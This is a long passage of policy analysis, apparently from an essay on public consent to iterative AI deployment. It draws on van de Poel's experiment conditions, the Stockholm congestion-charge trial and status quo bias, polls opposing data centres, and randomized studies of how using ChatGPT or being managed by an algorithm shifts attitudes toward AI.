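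Medical researchers ask their subjects for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same for new technologies. Van de Poel argues that this fails because it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect, a single refusal could block a project that would greatly benefit everyone else, and the information a rational person would want may not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that requiring a unanimous vote would be too strict, while a majority vote may no longer be informed consent.

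He instead derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics, using codes for research on human beings such as the Nuremberg Code as his guide:

- *Avoiding harm.* Those running the experiment first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks (1). They monitor data and risks while protecting privacy (2), are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment (3), contain the risks as far as is reasonable (4) and scale up deliberately (5). They keep the set-up flexible, so that society does not become locked in to the technology (6), and do not undermine society's resilience (7).
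- *Doing good.* It is reasonable to expect social benefits (8), and responsibilities are clear, including the responsibility for stopping (9).
- *Respecting autonomy.* The subjects have information about the experiment (10), democratically legitimate bodies approve it (11), and the subjects can influence it (12) and withdraw from it (13).
- *Justice.* Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or particularly profit from it (14). Hazards and benefits fall fairly (15), and any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation (16).

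OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began with a small model and included outside research on the larger ones, met some of the conditions for avoiding harm reasonably well. Autonomy and justice are harder for a developer to secure. Users can withdraw by closing their accounts, but that does not protect them, or people who never had accounts, from what others do with AI. A company also cannot give itself democratic approval.

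A parliament's approval would not be enough either, because a majority could sacrifice a minority for its own benefit. Van de Poel's conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice are meant to prevent this. In the example above, a parliament might approve the 1-in-10,000 risk, but nobody could easily compensate 10 million victims at once.

The condition about benefits is probably the weakest. Van de Poel requires only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit, not a favourable ratio of benefit to risk, since nobody can calculate one when the risks are unknown. This avoids Starr's false precision, but almost any developer can claim to meet the condition.

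*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, turns the conditions into procedures for schools. Researchers would run small tests in controlled settings before moving to field experiments. The rules get stricter as the software does more on its own. On a scale of six levels of automation, gradual testing becomes a requirement at level four, where the teacher begins to hand over supervision. Teachers and pupils could report problems from within the program. If early tests showed that a school was becoming dependent on the software, the ethics committee might have to pass the decision to a public committee.

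Unlike a school trial, the release of a chatbot to the general public has no list of participants and nobody who can end it. In the European Union, elected legislators passed the AI Act, which goes some way towards democratic approval. But Kieslich and colleagues note that the EU leaves risk assessment mainly to companies, and that experts largely judge how much risk is acceptable, with no legal duty to consult the people affected. The Act classes AI systems that settle legal disputes as high-risk, but not chatbots that give citizens legal advice, so a tenant could face a claim written with a tool that did not have to pass the stricter checks.

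### Refusing in time

People's ability to refuse a technology also depends on timing. In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge wrote that people can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, changing it is hard. The writer Evgeny Morozov chose this dilemma for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quoting Collingridge's remark that by then "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

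Iterative deployment is an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning in small steps while change is still easy. Van de Poel traces that idea to the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who both preferred trial and error to grand plans. But each release also makes society more dependent on AI. While the developer learns how a chatbot fails, schools redesign their homework around it and firms stop hiring people for the tasks it now does. Early release keeps refusal possible only if society learns faster than it comes to depend on the product.

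Several public disputes over algorithms show how much the timing matters.

In 2017 Toronto announced a "smart city" district with a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sensors would collect data, and AI would help manage energy, parking and waste. Residents, activists, academics and journalists objected to the surveillance, and the project ended after three years. The company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the protests may not have been decisive. The opponents acted early, when there was little to undo, but they had to predict the harms, and their predictions were never tested.

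UK ministers cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and an algorithm helped set the grades instead. Students all got their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. After widespread criticism, the government dropped the algorithm within days. The system was still easy to abandon when people learned about its effects, because it was new and the teachers' grades were ready to replace it.

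In the Netherlands, public outcry came too late to prevent the harm. Officials used a biased algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused thousands of parents. Each accused family saw only its own case, whereas the British students could see at once that thousands of others had the same complaint. The outcry brought down the government in 2021, but its resignation did not restore what the families had lost.

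These people expressed their refusal through protest, the press and politics, rather than by using or not using a product. This worked partly because a public authority was responsible and had to answer to them. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also pulled back from selling facial recognition to American police after public concern, but there too the customers were public bodies. People who dislike what a private chatbot does to their town have no obvious public authority to hold responsible. These cases are also famous because the refusals succeeded, so they cannot show how often people try to stop an algorithm and fail.

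### Opposition to data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, give the public a more direct way to refuse. A chatbot can reach a town without anybody's permission, but a data centre needs land, electricity and often water, and local officials usually have to approve the site. Alberto, in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, a compilation by the writer of a newsletter on AI, shows how quickly opinion has moved:

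| Poll | Position | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post–Schar School, Virginia voters | Comfortable with a data centre nearby | 69% (2023) | 35% (2026) |
| Change Research, US voters | Support building data centres locally | 51% (March 2025) | 25–26% (April 2026) |
| Marquette Law School, Wisconsin voters | Costs of large data centres outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 70% (February 2026) |

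In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly. According to Alberto, data centres had overtaken nuclear plants as the local infrastructure Americans most oppose. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll in October still found about two-thirds opposed to new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed to them in their own communities.

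This opposition grew while more people were using AI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that using AI means accepting its risks. A person can use a chatbot to help her object to a nearby data centre without contradicting herself, because she can want the service but not the noise or higher electricity bills.

But these polls are weak evidence of how people view the larger dangers of AI. About half of the opponents in Gallup's poll cited the use of resources such as water and energy, and others worried about their quality of life or the local economy. They might object just as much to a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

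Some of the opposition may also rest on mistakes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres help to pay for schools and keep property taxes down, according to Alberto, yet 51% of residents believe that they make tax bills worse. If ignorance undermines a user's consent, it does not undermine a resident's refusal in quite the same way. A patient may refuse an operation she does not understand, but her agreement to one would not entitle a surgeon to perform it. The comparison is weaker when a refusal also deprives other people of a benefit, such as money for a school. In that case, a council should want better reasons than poll results.

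Even a well-informed council that turns down a data centre is deciding only about the building. Its refusal can protect the town's water supply, but the developer may build in the next county, and a tenant in the town could still receive a claim that a chatbot wrote.

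## Did experience make people accept earlier technologies?

According to step 4 of the argument for wide release, people who experience a technology and learn what it does well and badly will come to accept its reasonable risks. In Stockholm, residents who had opposed a charge for driving into the city centre came to support it after living with it. The charge endangered nobody, so this case can test only part of step 4. But researchers surveyed the public before, during and after the charge was introduced, so their data can be used to examine why people changed their minds.

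### How experience might change minds

The simplest explanation for acceptance is repetition. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that encountering something repeatedly is enough to make people like it more. By "mere exposure" he meant only that people could perceive the thing, whether or not they benefited from it. Some of his evidence came from experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. If mere exposure explains acceptance, support should rise with the number of encounters, even among people who gain nothing from them. In practice, liking often rises with repetition and then falls. Unlike nonsense words, a chatbot also has consequences for its users, who may grow more annoyed each week if it keeps inventing references.

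Direct experience can also make an opinion stronger without making it more favourable. Earlier researchers had found that people's attitudes predict their behaviour better when formed through direct experience than when formed second hand. Fazio and Zanna (1978), in *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, examined whether people's confidence in their attitudes explains the difference. If it does, experience should produce firmer supporters and firmer opponents. A patient who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot would become harder to win over than someone who has only read about such cases.

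Experience may instead correct mistaken fears. People expect a new technology to be worse than it is, try it, and revise their beliefs. Their view of its effects should then become more favorable as their support grows, and people who still think it useless should still oppose it. Step 4 depends on this mechanism, because people would be accepting the technology for what they had learned about it. Experience can also reduce support, if the technology turns out worse than people expected.

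Finally, people may adjust to whatever is already in place. Suppose a toll costs €2 and saves a driver ten minutes. Before the toll exists, she values the ten minutes at €1.50 and opposes the toll. Once she has the faster journey, losing it would bother her more than gaining it pleased her, so she now values the same ten minutes at €2.50 and wants to keep the toll, even though she has learned nothing new about it. If people come to accept a toll because it is the status quo, support should rise in almost every group once the toll is in place, whatever people believe about its effects, and should weaken when somebody proposes a further change.

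### The Stockholm trial

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls during the next term. Her party won, but nationally it needed the support of the Greens, who demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that opponents' most persistent argument was that the charge lacked democratic legitimacy.

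Stockholm's congestion charge trial began in January 2006 and lasted seven months. On weekdays, drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city, up to €6 a day. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that officials had hoped to cut traffic across the ring by 10 to 15%. Traffic fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. Evaluators wrote almost 30 reports on the trial's effects, including those on emissions and taxis.

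The authorities then switched the charge off, and in September the city's residents voted on whether to bring it back, with 53% of valid votes in favour. The parties that won that day's election had opposed the charge but had promised to respect the result, and they reintroduced it in August 2007.

Eliasson put together six surveys in which Stockholmers said how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The percentages leave out those who answered "don't know":

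| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial, during the debate | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

Unlike the others, the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county as a whole. That difference is far too small to explain why support doubled between 2005 and 2011.

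The referendum left out commuters from surrounding municipalities, who could pay the charge every day without having a binding say in whether it continued. Several of these municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and adding all the votes together gives a majority against the charge. Eliasson warns against making much of this total, because only municipalities with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge held a vote.

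### Why opinion turned

Eliasson tracked support for the charge and belief in its benefits to test commentators' usual explanation for the change, that drivers saw the traffic disappear and realised they had been wrong. Belief in the benefits rose a little when the trial began, then stayed level between 2006 and 2007 while support rose by 12 points. By 2010 and 2011, belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, but support stayed high.

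Support also rose in groups where correcting people's fears should have made little difference. Among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. It rose from 15% to 53% among car owners who paid often, and from 63% to 90% among people who believed in large benefits. At any one time, self-interest and belief in the benefits strongly affected whether a person supported the charge, but neither can explain most of the change over the years.

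In *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) surveyed people in Stockholm before and after the trial. Respondents found less congestion, less pollution and fewer parking problems than they had expected, and the charge cost them less than they had feared. The researchers concluded instead that acceptance rose because people experienced these benefits.

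Both accounts may be partly right. Belief in the benefits also rose during the trial in Eliasson's surveys, so pleasant surprises probably helped at the start, but they cannot easily explain the years that followed. The questionnaires also don't show whether belief in the benefits or support for the policy came first, because people may see more benefits in a policy once they like it. Eliasson cites research by Schade and Baum in which people who expected to lose from road pricing also thought it would work less well.

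Repetition does not explain the pattern well either. Support fell before the trial even though newspapers covered the charge almost daily. The tone of the coverage may have mattered more than its amount. Before the trial, 39% of articles on the charge were negative and 3% were positive; afterwards, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. According to *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, press coverage became more favourable at about the same time as public opinion, mostly as positive articles replaced neutral ones. Journalists may have influenced public opinion, followed it, or reported the same reduced traffic that the public saw.

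Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. When people have no settled view on a new issue, they borrow one from an issue that resembles it. Opponents of the charge called it a toll or a tax, and supporters called it an environmental measure, so the debate became a moral one about whether driving was wrong. After the referendum, politicians of all parties endorsed the charge and agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass, which signaled to motorists that driving was acceptable. The charge became a technical matter, and people stopped being angry about it. Eliasson admits that no single explanation is conclusive. If he is right, a good part of the change in opinion came from a vote and a political bargain, and experience of the charge alone would not have produced it.

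People also gave inaccurate accounts of how they had changed. Private car trips across the ring fell by about 30%, but drivers' answers about their habits implied a fall of only 5 to 10%. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the same year, only 13% said so. Many supporters had apparently forgotten that they ever held a different view, so asking people whether a technology has changed their minds is an unreliable way to find out.

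### The pull of the status quo

Evidence from other cities more strongly suggests that people come to accept a charge because it has become the status quo. Gothenburg, a smaller Swedish city with less congestion, introduced a charge in January 2013, and support rose there too. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) surveyed residents before and after, and concluded that status quo bias was the main cause of the change and that none of it came from benefits being larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and also attributed the rise to acceptance of the current situation, rather than to changes in people's underlying attitudes or in how they saw their own interests.

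Stockholm does not seem to have been unusually receptive to congestion charging before it introduced its charge. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares it with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Opinion in the three cities had been similar before Stockholm's charge, but support was later much higher in Stockholm, even after the researchers allowed for other influences.

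Experience still made some difference to individuals. Gothenburg residents became more accepting of the charge if they found it fairer than they had expected or thought it had improved the environment, and less accepting if they found it less fair or saw no improvement. This is consistent with people learning from experience, and it means that acceptance did not rise for everyone, although it rose overall.

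New York began charging drivers to enter Lower Manhattan on 5 January 2025. In a poll later published by the business group Partnership for New York City, 27% of voters across New York State supported the charge and 47% opposed it, almost the same as in a December poll by Siena College. Yet 59% said President Trump should allow it to continue. Some of them may have disliked federal interference, but many were evidently willing to keep a charge they did not support.

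By May, a Siena poll found 39% in favour and 41% against, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025). Streetsblog compared this with a chart of the "Valley of Political Death", the dip in support for charging plans elsewhere just before they start. The polls may have worded their questions differently, so the recovery in New York is less certain than the one in Stockholm.

If status quo acceptance explains most of the Stockholm result, the case gives only limited support to step 4. People may get used to a bad toll by the same process as a sensible one, so their acceptance would not show that they had weighed the costs and found them reasonable. Eliasson asks whether anyone should advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy on the grounds that voters will like it afterwards, and he worries that this reasoning invites paternalism. The referendum eased the problem in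 Stockholm, because residents could still have refused to bring the charge back.

In September 2014, 55% of Gothenburg voters asked the city to abolish its congestion charge. The referendum was only advisory, and politicians kept the charge because they had committed its revenue to a large package of transport projects that included a rail tunnel.

### What happened when the charge changed

Stockholm's charge stayed almost the same for ten years, and support rose above 70%. In January 2016 the authorities raised the peak charge by 75% and extended it to a busy bypass that had been free. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support then dropped to 60%, although the media hardly covered the change. In Gothenburg, support also fell after the authorities raised the peak charge by 22% in 2015.

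Habit may not be the whole reason. The 2016 increase had little effect on travel times, so drivers paid more without noticing much improvement. Börjesson also suspects that people began to see the charge as just another tax, whose revenue paid for projects few would use. But support for charging on the bypass rose from 47% before the change to 53% after it, so people were getting used to the new charge there while the whole system became less popular.

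Börjesson concludes that cities should not start with a simple system and plan to revise it over time, because revisions reduce support. Her advice directly conflicts with iterative deployment. If AI resembles the toll in this respect, people who have grown used to one model may have accepted little beyond that model, and the developer would have to win their acceptance again with each release. The comparison is imperfect, because a higher toll visibly takes more money from drivers, while a new model may simply work better, which users will probably welcome. But a more capable model can also bring new dangers, and people's comfort with the old one is not evidence that they accept these dangers.

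### Voting before the trial

Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008 held referendums on congestion charging without a trial, and more than 70% of voters in each city rejected it. The University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period* uses Schuitema's research to explain these defeats. The comparison with Stockholm is suggestive, because about two-thirds of Stockholmers with an opinion opposed the charge just before their own trial began. Stockholm would probably have rejected the charge too if it had voted in 2005.

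Nobody can know whether a trial would have reversed the results in Edinburgh or Manchester. Gothenburg had its charge for more than a year and a half before its referendum and still voted against it. Schuitema says that a trial with no visible benefits will probably reduce acceptance, and she advises holding it where organisers are sure that the effects will be good, such as a city with serious traffic problems. That is sensible advice for someone who wants a charge to pass, but it makes successful trials weaker evidence of whether people would accept charges in general, because organisers would have picked the places most likely to succeed.

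### Nuclear plants and automated cars

Drivers see most of what a toll does within weeks. It is harder to learn the risks of a nuclear plant from experience, because someone can live beside one for 30 years, and know its traffic and noise, without ever experiencing its worst danger, a meltdown.

If people who live near a nuclear plant think better of nuclear power than people elsewhere do, familiarity is only one possible reason. They or someone in their household may work at the plant, or their town may depend on the taxes it pays. People who feared the plant may have moved away or never moved in, which would make local opinion more favourable even if nobody had changed their mind. To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher would have to follow the same residents from before the plant opened and look separately at those with no money at stake. Asking them about a second plant would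 also help, because people who have merely adjusted to the first might defend it and still oppose another.

An accident can lead countries to give up a technology they have used for decades without a major accident, even if it happened elsewhere. After the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums the following year, and Italy closed its plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government decided to shut down all the country's reactors, although it had extended their working lives only a year earlier. These political decisions do not show how much opinion changed among people living near the plants.

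This reaction can be rational, because one accident can teach people more about a rare danger than decades without one. But it means that years of use without an accident may not prepare the public to accept the risk after one happens.

Some people ride in automated cars, while others only share the street with them. A passenger in a driverless taxi can notice that it brakes gently and keeps its distance. If she trusts such cars more after the ride, she may be correcting a mistaken fear. But people who book these taxis probably already trusted the technology more than others did, so comparing them with people who have never ridden in one would exaggerate the ride's effect. A fairer experiment would offer rides to people at random and survey everyone, including those not offered a ride, before, after and again months later. Even then, passengers would learn from a smooth trip how comfortable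 the car is, but very little about how often such cars kill someone.

Cyclists and pedestrians experience robotaxis differently from passengers, and without choosing to. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the robotaxi dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. Cruise's passengers may have had many uneventful rides by then, but their satisfaction could not show whether the cars were safe for people outside them.

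### Which conditions hold for AI

Stockholmers could see both what the congestion charge cost them and that the roads were emptier. A chatbot's user sees the benefit to herself and some of the errors, but usually not the harm to other people, such as a stranger who receives a fraudulent message that the same system wrote. Even in Stockholm, where the effects were unusually visible, drivers did not notice most of the reduction in their own driving.

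Feedback also came quickly, because traffic fell as soon as the trial began. Some of AI's failures show up just as fast. A lawyer may discover within a day that a chatbot has invented a court case. But schools may need years to find out how AI affects pupils' writing, and a rare catastrophe gives no feedback until it happens.

The authorities could end the trial by switching off the charge, and traffic could return to the old pattern. A company can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one it has published for others to copy, such as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI eventually released. Withdrawing a chatbot also does not bring back the jobs or habits people gave up while they had it.

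Residents also knew they would vote after the trial, and all the parties had promised to obey the result. The vote gave residents a reason to pay attention to the evidence and a way to act on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT without setting a date for the public to decide whether to keep it.

A small public use of AI could meet all four conditions. A city might let a chatbot answer questions about housing benefit for seven months, publish its mistakes along with the reduction in waiting times, return to human staff, and then let residents vote on whether to bring the chatbot back. Residents would be judging one service whose effects they had seen, so a developer could not infer from their vote whether the public accepts the risks of its next model.

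## Does using AI change a person's views of it?

Everyone in Stockholm got the congestion charge at the same time, so the surveys had no comparable group of residents without it. Researchers who study AI can create such a group by randomly choosing who uses a chatbot or takes instructions from an algorithm. They can then ask everyone what they think of AI. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the experience caused the difference.

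Several teams have run experiments on this question since early 2023, and their results appear to conflict. British adults who used ChatGPT for a few work tasks became less supportive of government limits on AI, but American workers managed by an algorithm did not change their views on AI in government.

### The people who choose to use AI

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI think better of it. Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, analysed answers that about 10,000 American adults gave in 2024. Only 15.1% trusted AI to diagnose an illness as much as a human expert or more. The odds of such trust were 90% higher among people who had used systems like ChatGPT than among people who had never heard of them or weren't sure. (If 10% of the people who had never heard of them trusted AI that much, 90% higher odds would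 mean about 17% of users.)

This may not be an effect of using ChatGPT. The odds were already 74% higher among people who had only heard of such systems, so most of the gap appears without any use. Users may also have been more trusting to begin with (selection), as people who book driverless taxis probably are. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which includes an analysis of AI use and attitudes in a Pew survey, acknowledges that a one-time survey cannot separate selection from an effect of use. Adjusting for age, education and politics helps only a little, because people who match on all three can still differ in how much they liked the idea of AI beforehand.

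A Danish panel survey shows how much people who go on to use AI can differ from others beforehand. In the spring of 2022, researchers asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. They asked the same people again in 2024, when 1,195 of them had tried ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of these future users already thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of the others. ChatGPT cannot have caused this gap of 27 percentage points, because it came out months after the first survey.

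The researchers also compared people who had given the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure that year, 29% of those who then tried ChatGPT saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who didn't try it. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users' odds of moving to this view rather than staying unsure were about three times those of non-users.

Among people who already had an opinion of AI in 2022, using ChatGPT was not associated with a more positive or more negative view, only with a lower chance of switching to "don't know". The panel therefore gives no sign that ChatGPT won over people who thought AI too risky, but only about 30 of the people who later used it held that view, too few to detect a modest change.

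Even this comparison is not an experiment. Undecided people who try a chatbot are probably more curious about AI than those who don't, and might have come to view it more favorably anyway. The participants were also about 65 years old on average, nearly half had diabetes, and only 13% of the users said they used ChatGPT often.

### When the algorithm is the boss

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning who would deal with an algorithm. Their paper appeared in the *British Journal of Political Science*, and King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises it. In their registered plan, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), they set out two competing predictions. Dealing with an algorithm might raise support for using algorithms in government whatever happened,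 because people get used to them, or the effect might depend on whether the algorithm had treated the person well.

In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. The survey included questions on whether an algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and placing police patrols. Respondents mostly opposed this, especially for decisions about punishment. The researchers then told the workers about two further jobs, cataloguing short texts for $1 and rating comments for $3. To make workers want the second job out of pride as well as for the money, the invitation described it as suitable for competent people who could see "the bigger picture".

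Three days later, the workers who took up the offer learned which job they had got. Chance settled three things:

- *The boss.* Either an algorithm or a named member of the hiring team, such as "Danielle", had supposedly judged the worker's suitability.
- *The outcome.* The worker got the $3 job or heard that she was less suitable for it and would do the $1 job.
- *The reading matter.* The job consisted of reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. They were mostly hopeful about AI, mostly gloomy about AI, or about the future of fashion.

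The two jobs were in fact identical, so the researchers could compare how well people worked. Four to seven days after the job (King's College London incorrectly says "weeks later"), the workers received a survey that appeared to come from an unrelated employer. It repeated the questions about government, and 1,502 people completed it.

Having an algorithm as a boss made people less satisfied with their assignment and reduced their effort. It also seems to have made their ratings of the comments less accurate, although the evidence for that is weaker. Many of those who did not get the better job complained. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", though people with the human boss, Danielle, made much the same complaint.

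Working under the algorithm did not detectably change workers' views on public policy. Margalit and Raviv combined eight policy questions into one index, and their estimates of the algorithm's effect on it ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, none distinguishable from zero. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given the worker the better job or refused it. A shorter set of questions asked right after the job also showed no effect, so the final result was not due to an early effect wearing off. Of the workers under the algorithm, 73% later correctly identified it as their boss, and adjusting for those who did not left the result unchanged.

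The comments did change people's views. Workers who read hopeful comments about AI moved up the index by 0.043 to 0.045 points compared with those who read about fashion, more than four times the largest estimated effect of the algorithmic boss. The shift was substantial on some questions. Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after hopeful comments and 8 points lower after gloomy ones. Views on food stamps and homeless shelters also moved. Views on parole and restraining orders, where people had been most opposed to AI, hardly changed.

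In Margalit and Raviv's study, workers who were initially sceptical of AI became more favourable to it after reading hopeful comments, and initial supporters became less favourable after reading gloomy ones. The researchers had expected that people might accept only the information that suited them. The workers' answers on unrelated policies, such as background checks for gun buyers, stayed the same, so the comments had not just changed their mood.

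Step 4 relies on first-hand experience, but in this experiment first-hand experience did not increase acceptance, while second-hand information did. However, the researchers deliberately made that information one-sided, with seven of the eight comments taking the same position, and people's views moved in whichever direction the researchers had chosen. A company could produce the same shift by explaining the benefits of its product well.

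The null result for experience has limits. The workers were told only once that an algorithm had made a decision about them, the decision was over $2, and it was actually made at random. Someone who loses a job or a visa to a computer's decision might well draw political conclusions. The workers also did not use AI for anything, and only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had been out for less than three months.

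Margalit and Raviv offer three explanations for why people's own dealings with an algorithm may not change their views on policy. People may not connect their experience to the question of what governments should do. They may make the connection but set their own case aside because they think policy should depend on what is good for society. Or they may apply the lesson only to similar decisions, so that being turned down by a hiring algorithm would affect only their views on algorithms in government hiring. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because none of its policy questions was about hiring.

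### When AI is a tool

Most people meet AI as something that helps them, and here the experiments find more change.

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. They all did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. The survey company could not build ChatGPT into the questionnaire, so everyone recruited already had an account. Only 30% used it weekly, though, and 23% said they never used it.

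Afterwards, the people who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Their fear of losing their own jobs to technology did not change.

This is the best experimental support for step 4, since people who had used AI were more willing to let it go ahead. But a person who polishes an email with ChatGPT learns that it writes good emails, and gets no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. Participants' concern about that threat seems to have fallen simply because the product impressed them.

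ChatGPT users also became more supportive of social policy. They were clearly more in favour of government-funded training, though the extra support came entirely from men. They were also slightly more in favour of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, but these smaller differences may be due to chance. Haslberger and his co-authors had predicted that people would want such protection because they feared for their own jobs. They did not find this fear, so they proposed that users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about others who would lose. They had not registered this explanation in advance, so it needs a separate test.

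If the explanation is right, these users wanted fewer restrictions on AI and more help for the people it harms, so they were not simply for or against AI. A survey that measured only whether they felt positive about AI would have missed one of these views.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2023 study in which some of the 220 participants chatted briefly with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more, and saw its abilities more critically and realistically. Their fear of AI fell in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract ones, and their hopes for what AI might do for society did not change.

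Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, gave people three 20-minute sessions with the real ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it raised their acceptance of AI, most of all when they explored it with guidance and had no practical task to finish. This kind of use also encouraged "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve all major problems, and uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. People who try out a chatbot to see what it can do may therefore become more confident in future systems than the current one justifies.

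### How long the change lasts

Haslberger and his co-authors set the tasks and asked their questions in a single session of about half an hour. Someone who has just had help from a chatbot may answer differently a month later.

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 453 American professionals, such as marketers, managers and grant writers, in January and February 2023. Each did two writing tasks, and between the tasks a random half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it. ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The people with ChatGPT were also more worried that AI would replace workers in their occupation (0.27 SD), more excited that it would make those workers more productive (0.38 SD), and more optimistic about AI overall (0.21 SD). SD stands for standard deviation, a measure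 of how far people's answers typically lie from the average.

Within two weeks all three effects were gone, and they were still absent after two months. But people who had received access to ChatGPT were still more likely to use it in their jobs after two months (42%, compared with 27% of the others). Their new feelings about AI may have faded, or, as Noy and Zhang mention, the people who had not received access may have caught up with those who had, because everyone was hearing about ChatGPT that spring.

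The British results came from different questions, so they may not have faded in the same way. But they don't establish a lasting change of mind.

### Trials with newer chatbots

All the experiments on views about AI so far were either small laboratory studies or took place in the first half of 2023 or soon after. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out that workplaces had barely adopted AI tools at the time of the British experiment, and that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

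The best recent evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studied people's willingness to confide in AI. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. One round used OpenAI's GPT-4o in autumn 2025, and another used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026.

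After talking to a chatbot, 70.1% of participants said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But the group sizes suggest that about 68% of the chatbot group had wanted AI in the first place, so their preference for it rose by only two or three points. In the other group, the share who wanted AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% after they talked to a human. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and found it better than they had feared. This isn't certain, because the questions before and after differed slightly and the study had no comparison group that talked to no one.

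In the experiment, people rated the chatbot clearly above a human only if they had chosen it. Those who got it against their wishes were, on most measures, no happier than people who talked to a stranger, although another AI model judged the chatbot's replies to be just as empathetic. People who choose to use AI start with a better opinion of it and also seem to have a better experience with it, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how people will feel when an employer or a public office makes them use it.

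Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers decided at random what they would talk about. They asked before and after whether people would choose AI to discuss a personal problem:

| Daily topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 31.6% | 43.2% |
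| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal matters | 20.2% | 19.0% |

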